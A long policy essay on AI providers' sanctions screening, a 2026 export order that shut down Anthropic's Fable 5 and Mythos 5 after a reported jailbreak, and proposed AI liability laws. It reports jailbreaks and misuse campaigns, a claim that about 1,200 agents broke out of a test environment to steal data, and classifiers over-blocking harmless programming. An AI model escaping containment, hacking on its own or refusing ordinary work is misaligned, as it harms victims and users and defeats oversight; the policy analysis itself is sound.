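A paid account comes with a name and a billing country, and the bank that issued the card has usually screened its holder. The provider can compare the name with OFAC's sanctions list, but many people who aren't on the list share a name with someone who is. A date of birth or passport number would settle most of these matches, but a company that asks only for an email address and a phone number has neither. Even passport checks wouldn't expose a missile maker's front company in Dubai, because the employee who opens the account can show a genuine passport.

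A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from. It is the best evidence that a user is in an embargoed territory, but it is almost useless for detecting a fraudster in the United States. It can also be misleading. Slack, for example, closed the accounts of people who had only visited Iran.

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule makes it important for providers to know who owns their business customers. Providers can buy ownership data, but the data depends on public records, and many countries publish little. In March 2025, the US Treasury made ownership harder to check by exempting American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register.

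Ownership records don't show looser ties. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to selected organisations so they could find flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The officials may have had intelligence that no provider could have found in ownership records, or they may have been wrong.

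Providers also compare accounts, looking for shared cards, phone numbers, devices or habits, which can reveal groups that checks on single accounts would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. But links between accounts only help once a provider has identified at least one of them, and they can fail even then. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI had banned her first.

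To judge conduct, providers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and flag or block suspicious ones. They also search past conversations for patterns, which requires storing those conversations. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had real downsides with customers.

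### Cases that providers found late

The largest AI companies publish reports on misuse they have found, and in several cases they found it after the damage had begun. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts after the criminal had stolen the data.

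In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-backed group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that the attackers had posed as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic eventually caught the group from its activity, so the piece goes too far in concluding that nothing in a prompt distinguishes a defensive test from an attack. But a single request may well look innocent, and a provider that has to wait for a pattern will often detect misuse late.

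North Korean IT workers are even harder to identify by their conduct. They take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and send their wages to the North Korean government. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that such workers, or people who behaved like them, had used their models to write job applications and then do the work. Sanctions prohibit serving these workers, but most of their requests are for ordinary programming help, which a provider watching for dangerous requests would not flag.

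Refusing a user doesn't always stop the harm. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports indicating that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

These reports can't show what share of prohibited actors the providers find, because nobody knows how many go undetected. The providers also choose which cases to publish and may prefer those that make their investigators look good.

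### The million false alarms

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 0.01%, or 10,000, are prohibited actors. It uses a screening tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of lawful users. The tool flags 9,000 prohibited actors and about one million lawful users, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

In general, if a share *q* of users is prohibited, and a screen catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of correct flags is *qd/[qd + (1 − q)f]*. When *q* is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless *f* is also tiny. For half the flags to be correct, this screen could wrongly flag only about one lawful user in 11,000.

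The provider could have staff review the flags. At ten minutes per flag, that would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 93 people. It could instead ask every flagged user for a passport. If one lawful user in ten refused or failed the check, the provider would lose about 100,000 lawful customers.

A second screen would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it were also as accurate as the first, it would leave 8,100 prohibited actors and about 10,000 lawful users flagged, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes tend to overlap. An Iranian student in Lisbon who visits her parents may fail both a location check and a name check for the same innocent reason.

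A screen that produces false alarms can still be worth using if it prevents enough harm. In the earlier cutoff example, a lawful user was worth $500 to society and a prohibited one did $100,000 of harm. On those figures, closing all one million accounts would prevent $900 million of harm and cost about $500 million. If the average prohibited user did only $10,000 of harm, the screen would prevent $90 million of harm at the same cost. The average could easily be lower than that, because prohibited users include cartel relatives doing homework.

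Screening conduct is also difficult because the provider has to judge every request. If each lawful user sends 1,000 requests a year and a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will flag about 9.5% of them at least once a year, assuming the errors are independent. Closing an account after one flag would therefore be far too harsh, even with a very accurate classifier.

More of a provider's flags will be correct if it screens groups in which prohibited actors are more common. Suppose one million people ask for an advanced hacking feature and 0.1% of them are prohibited. The same screen would catch 900 prohibited actors and wrongly flag about 10,000 lawful users, so one flag in 12 would be correct. This is a good reason to require identity documents for a few sensitive capabilities rather than for every account.

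The screen also misses 1,000 prohibited actors. If they are all sanctioned people paying $20 a month, then, as in the earlier penalty example, the base penalty is $12 million in an ordinary case that the provider hasn't disclosed. The flags may also count against the provider. A one-in-112 chance that a flagged user is prohibited is hardly knowledge, but OFAC could say that the flag gave the provider reason to look further.

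### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to keep people from using the model's hacking capabilities.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail), and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

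An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

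Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. None of the five kinds of evidence would have been sufficient. If Anthropic had blocked foreign network addresses, foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access. An American driving licence proves identity but usually not citizenship. The export regulations also treat permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status as well.

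Business customers posed a further problem. If a bank builds a model into its own software, the provider sees requests from the bank, not from the employee who typed them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that companies might have to trace every tool that called the models and identify the foreign employees who could use it.

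### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on social media that the jailbreak opened up Mythos's hacking abilities and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks said the administration had then acted reluctantly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for brushing off the first warnings. Several sources told Fox that the government had said this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

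*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision, who said officials also acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody from the White House had mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

Anthropic disputed most of the government's account. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said that officials had given no details in their first call. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times without hearing an objection. The company described the jailbreak as narrow. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying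 Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but anyone with access to those models could repeat its tests, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask. The suspicion about China would be a stronger reason for restricting Mythos, because a hostile government with the full model wouldn't need a jailbreak. But that suspicion depends on a single anonymous source, and it doesn't explain why it was dangerous for an ordinary Canadian to use Fable 5.

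Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made that assessment. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

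### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a rule covering citizens of every foreign country. The second is a power Congress granted in 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

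Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic was exporting anything, given the bureau's long-standing view of hosted software. Inside the United States, the government's theory requires a "release" of technology to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not release technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code.

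Commerce could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers, as Anthropic has complained. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, although copying a model this way may be easier than reconstructing source code.

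The procedure was controversial too. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that an executive order issued ten days earlier had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law prescribes for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that such a letter didn't need one.

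Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued to overturn the order, filed its complaint on 23 June. It said the shutdown had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made a court ruling on these questions less likely.

### How access returned

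Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and had promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to report malicious activity, and he kept the right to restore the licence requirement if it broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

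The new classifier interrupts harmless programming and debugging more often than the old one did. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones would get through, which it calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin, most of which are harmless, and Anthropic puts Amazon's discovery in this group. After the order, Anthropic extended the blocking to behaviour that it considered routine defensive work.

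This resembles over-compliance by banks and websites. The government objected to one technique that got through but didn't penalize Anthropic for blocking lawful requests by mistake. The order can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had chosen a wide margin before the government intervened. A mistaken block also does less harm to a Fable 5 user than losing a bank account does to a customer. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model, so most people with a harmless bug to fix will still get help.

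### What the order can teach about liability

The episode is poor evidence about strict liability. Anthropic knew that foreign nationals were using both models, so leaving them online would have been a knowing violation, and a fault-based rule would have led to the same shutdown. The order was also sudden, came with a threat of prosecution and applied to a single company, which was already suing the Pentagon over a different dispute. OFAC's rules, by contrast, are public and apply to every American firm, and violations often lead to nothing worse than a letter.

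The episode is better evidence about rules that a company can't apply precisely. Anthropic could see names, cards and network addresses, but the order depended on citizenship and immigration status, so Anthropic could comply only by refusing everyone. Its American customers lost the models for more than two weeks, although nobody had prohibited serving them. Access to Mythos 5 began to return when Lutnick replaced the nationality test with a list of named organisations, which Anthropic could check quickly. More time would also have helped, because with six months' notice Anthropic might have collected passports and residence permits from people willing to send them to get access to Fable 5.

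Sanctions law also requires more precision than any provider can achieve, since no screen finds every listed person. Yet American AI companies haven't closed their services to the public because of it. Prohibited actors are a tiny share of their users, and OFAC's penalties are small for ordinary violations that a firm discloses. In June most of the world's population became prohibited overnight, and the government threatened criminal penalties from the start. Those differences probably contributed more to the shutdown than the impossibility of perfect compliance did.

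The order may have had effects beyond the shutdown. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may restrict a model even where the law doesn't require it.

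### Limits and identity checks that providers chose

Providers also turn away users whom no government has told them to refuse. Anthropic's older rule covered only customers located in China and other unsupported regions, so it missed their subsidiaries abroad. In 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies majority-owned from those regions. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The ban is a business and security decision, not over-compliance in the strict sense, because fear of a penalty doesn't explain it. But it shows that a provider may accept large losses to avoid serving a group it thinks dangerous. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, continued to sell to Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Singapore.

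Like OFAC's rule, an ownership rule is easy to apply to a subsidiary that uses its parent's name but hard to apply to one that hides the connection, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest.

Leading companies now ask some users, but not most, for identity documents. Anthropic requires a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, for a few uses and some routine safety checks, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude* (June 2026). Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, collects and holds the images. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy change effective 8 July added checks for people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal.

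Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that build on its models to verify an individual's identity before using some of the most advanced ones. In February 2026 it began offering verified security professionals easier access to its models' hacking abilities.

Checking only flagged accounts and sensitive features makes sense because it puts the burden where prohibited actors are more common. It also gives an innocent person a way to clear their name, which a blocked Cuban researcher doesn't have. But an identity check establishes only who somebody is. It will find a listed person who uses a genuine document but not a criminal with no record, although a criminal who has shown a passport has more reason to fear the police. It also excludes lawful people who lack a passport or don't want to give one to a company they don't know.

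### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make any of these checks, because it has no accounts to verify and no conversations to search. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user can remove much of that training by altering the parameters. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control, but only at the right chokepoints.

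The case for the order on Anthropic in June 2026 was weaker because foreign intelligence services could still use Kimi K2.7 after Fable 5 was shut down. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes its models' parameters.

An American court has considered whether sanctions can apply to software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's cryptocurrency deposits so outsiders can't easily tell who withdrew what. North Korean hackers used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and OFAC put it on the SDN List in 2022. By then its developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove the central programs.

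Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that these Tornado Cash programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. It also rejected OFAC's arguments that they were contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties, and that they were services, because they ran without anyone doing any work. The judges accepted that criminals would go on using Tornado Cash but said updating the law was up to Congress. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

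The Tornado Cash ruling gives open-weight models only limited protection. Nobody could remove Tornado Cash from Ethereum, but whoever has a copy of a model can delete it or refuse to share it. Many developers also keep the copyright in their models and attach licence terms. A court could therefore find that a model is property even after thousands of people have downloaded it. The Fifth Circuit also decided only what OFAC may block, not whether people who publish software are responsible for what others do with it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on whether he had conspired to violate sanctions.

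The court's practical point also applies to open-weight models. OFAC's listing couldn't stop a North Korean hacker from using Tornado Cash because no one could turn him away. Requiring the developer of an open-weight model to screen its users would fail for the same reason, so lawmakers would have to place duties on people who can still refuse users.

The developer decides before publication, and that single decision applies to every user, including missile makers and students.

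Companies that rent out computing power can check some users of open-weight models. The largest of these models need about 8 to 16 data-centre chips to run, which few people own, so many users will rent the chips or buy access from a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can make all the checks described above. A company that only rents out the chips can check names, payments and ownership but may never see the prompts. The November 2026 rule on chips wouldn't require it to look, since the rule's threshold is roughly 50 to 100 times what one of these models needs. Smaller models run on a good laptop, with no company involved.

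For those, the remaining duties would fall on businesses a criminal must deal with after using the model. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce part of a dangerous virus, whichever model the customer used and whether or not its developer knew about the misuse.

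## Liability rules proposed for AI developers

American lawmakers drafted several AI liability rules after AI agents hacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In one incident in summer 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data, according to a Taiwanese report on a Senate hearing (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Depending on their wording, some of these rules could also cover an agent that does exactly what a criminal tells it to do.

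### Strict liability for catastrophes

The strictest detailed proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

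The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for strict liability: frontier AI, like blasting or storing explosives, is dangerous even with safeguards, and victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. The second reason is good because courts do struggle to judge AI safeguards. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill doesn't require developers to keep the logs that might show this.

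An explosives case bears on whether a developer could avoid liability by blaming the user. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings, even though the thieves had caused the explosion on purpose. The ARCH Act likewise lists no defence based on a user's crime.

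Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, for which there is no minimum loss. 葉 reports that an executive from the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing about an AI model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. If an attack like that cut off a city's water, the developer could be liable even if the damage were modest.

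The other thresholds are also lower than they look, because harm can add up over 12 months. If one developer's models cause 100 separate deaths in a year, the bill treats them together as a catastrophe. The family of a person murdered in March might therefore have no claim until November, when enough other people had died. The bill could also cover ordinary crimes if the developer's chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

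The bill tries to spare small developers by covering only those that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that each state could change. The bill applies this threshold to companies, although the institute's summary describes it as a threshold for models. A large developer would therefore still be covered if it trained a smaller model, but a startup that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would be exempt.

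It also exempts resellers, cloud companies, businesses that build on a model and ordinary users, unless the developer controls them. This makes sense for a florist with a chatbot on its website, but less sense for a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model, because the host can screen users and the developer can't. Other laws, such as negligence, would still apply to the host.

The bill also voids any contract that makes one of these companies cover the developer's liability. A developer could stop dealing with a Dubai reseller that never checked its customers, but it couldn't make the reseller pay for the resulting harm.

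### Punitive damages and developers that can't pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for strict liability in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

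Weil's 2024 article addresses a weakness in any rule that relies on compensation. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the difference between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a $50 million cyberattack and a 0.001% chance of enabling a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year, but the developer ignores nearly all of it because it could not pay for such a disaster. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller attack happens, the developer expects to pay that $10 million a year before any disaster makes it unable to pay. If the smaller harm has probability *q*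 and the disaster has probability *r* and would cost *L*, the extra damages should be *rL/q*.

Nobody can measure *r* well, and a jury that guessed ten times too high would add $10 billion in punitive damages instead of $1 billion. Even the $1 billion award may be unconstitutional, because it is 20 times the $50 million in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful.

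Smaller developers may be unable to pay for even an attack that causes $50 million in harm. Suppose a startup owns $20 million, and a $300,000 safeguard would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability the startup can lose only the $20 million it owns, so the safeguard saves it 1% of that, or $200,000, and the startup doesn't buy it.

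Under negligence, the startup would buy the safeguard. Without it, the startup expects to pay 2% of $20 million, or $400,000. With it, the startup has taken due care and owes nothing. Strict liability can therefore produce less care than negligence when a firm is too poor to pay full damages, assuming the court correctly recognises due care.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer with $50 million at stake has a reason to charge careless developers more or insist on the safeguard. The ARCH Act has no such requirement, although, according to its findings, victims and businesses may be unable to insure against these harms.

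Developers might struggle to find liability insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to business policies that excludes harm from generative AI. Insurers prefer risks like car crashes, which mostly happen independently, whereas a single jailbreak could affect thousands of a developer's customers in the same week.

American nuclear plants each buy about $500 million of private insurance and share the cost of any larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool could give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety. But Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability, and a similar cap would weaken AI developers' incentive to prevent the largest accidents, which is the problem Weil wants punitive damages to solve.

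### Two bills on AI agents

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to these cases because prosecutors have to prove intent. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that they must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks developers can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. That may be fair for a developer's own agents, but it is less convincing for misuse by customers, because a developer can know that some customers are hackers without knowing which ones.

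Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to change that law. As 葉 describes it, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking. Leading developers test their models for hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing. Liability would usually depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, which makes this a negligence rule.

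The test for operators, who run the agents, seems to require more. In 葉's account, an operator is liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage through hacking. This combines knowledge and recklessness, which lawyers normally treat as separate states of mind, and a court would need clearer wording.

Rogue agents prompted the bill, but Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also want to make developers and users liable for misuse of advanced models. The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases. Victims can sue hackers under the existing law, but since 2001 it has barred claims over negligently designed software. Unless the bill overrides that bar, victims may not be able to use the new rule against developers.

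Hawley and Murphy's bill would impose no liability on developers who take care, but could expose those who are merely careless to prosecution. Murphy's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, warns developers to put safety first "or face prison time". The bill is harsher on this point than sanctions law, which reserves prison for wilful violations.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes a strict rule instead. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It therefore requires no culpable mental state. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*,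 adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. This would help victims of cyberattacks, who usually have no contract with the developer.

The draft bill concerns harm caused by developers' AI agents. If a hacker orders an agent to break into a company, the developer will argue that the agent did as it was told and that the misconduct was the hacker's. The victim will reply that a properly designed agent would have refused. How much the bill helps victims of misuse depends on which argument its final wording supports.

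Neither proposal has an easy path through Congress. Hawley's call for new AI regulation sets him against the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This Congress also has little time left.

### Liability for a defective model

Lawyers often call product liability strict because a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the victim does have to prove that the product was defective. In design cases, American courts usually ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. A careful company will therefore normally win, as it would under negligence.

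Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI. One of its tests for liability is "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's hostile account, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Under a stricter standard, developers could also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects present when they deployed the system, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Serving a deceptive customer isn't by itself a defect, so even this standard would do little for someone harmed by such a customer if the provider had been careful.

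Individuals and state attorneys general could sue under the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, it would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. Covering earlier harm would compensate victims but could not change how developers had already acted.

Under the bill, a deployer, the business that puts a model to use, can ask a court to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers can't count on that protection if the developer has gone bankrupt, so they would have a reason to buy from developers with money or insurance. This might make it harder for small developers to find customers.

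The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill to its ARCH Act, would base liability on defects. It would require courts to consider how the developer controlled access, monitored use, tested the model and protected it against jailbreaks. Much of this is evidence of whether the developer took care. Following industry practice wouldn't be a full defence, so a developer couldn't escape liability for weak screening just by showing that its rivals' screening was equally weak.

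Unlike the ARCH Act, this bill requires developers to keep logs and test results for six years. If the records are missing, a court may assume they would have hurt the developer's case. This rule deals with a company that deletes its logs every night better than a knowledge rule does. But it would also require a company that values privacy to store years of records about innocent users.

The companion bill extends liability to hosts, resellers and other businesses whose conduct helped cause the harm. A company that runs an open-weight model for anyone who pays could therefore be liable if the model was defective. An open-weight developer couldn't blame a user who stripped out the safeguards if the developer should have known that publishing the model would make this possible.

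The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI accessed through the cloud. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

The directive covers only some of the losses a cyberattack can cause. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and they can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction of personal data. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

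The EU has no equivalent liability rule for AI cases that fall outside the Product Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses that lose money in an attack therefore have to rely on national law.

### Exemptions, safe harbours and a duty of care

The White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation takes the opposite approach to the ARCH Act, advising that states shouldn't be able to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. The user is the wrongdoer, and a developer that serves the whole country might otherwise face 50 different rules about other people's crimes. But under this advice, a provider could skip cheap and obvious checks without any state penalising it for what its users did.

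Some members of Congress want a broader limit on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft in June that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its final wording, the draft could block the ARCH Act in every state. Trahan's later CLAIM draft would give victims a federal claim instead.

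Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed a middle course in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI*. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteered. In return, certified developers would be protected from damages claims over their customers' misuse.

Ball's plan has an advantage over negligence because a developer would know the required precautions beforehand instead of learning them from a jury. But it shares the drawback Arlen sees in any full compliance defence, which is that a certified developer pays for none of the harm that remains. The plan therefore depends on how rigorous the certifying body is. If developers can choose among several certifiers, they may prefer the most lenient, so the government would have to be willing to shut down a lax one.

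The RISE Act, a narrower exemption, would protect developers from claims over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients. The text on congress.wiki excludes fraud, knowing misrepresentation and any use outside professional work, so the exemption wouldn't apply when a hacker uses a chatbot.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state AI rules while letting states offer greater protection. In misuse cases, it would mainly settle whether a developer owes any duty to people its users might hurt, which OpenAI is contesting in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Victims would still have to show that the developer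 breached that duty.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected exempting AI companies from liability. He told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. This is hard to reconcile with the White House framework, unless Bessent meant only harm that a system causes without a criminal's help.

Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But when a user does the harm, existing law mostly holds the developer liable only if the developer was at fault. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is still unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing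 to harm.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of Bessent's Treasury Department, already enforces a strict liability rule against AI providers. The rule applies only when the user is sanctioned, and penalties go to the government. Advice to the states about third parties' crimes wouldn't change it.

### Who pays for a $50 million cyberattack

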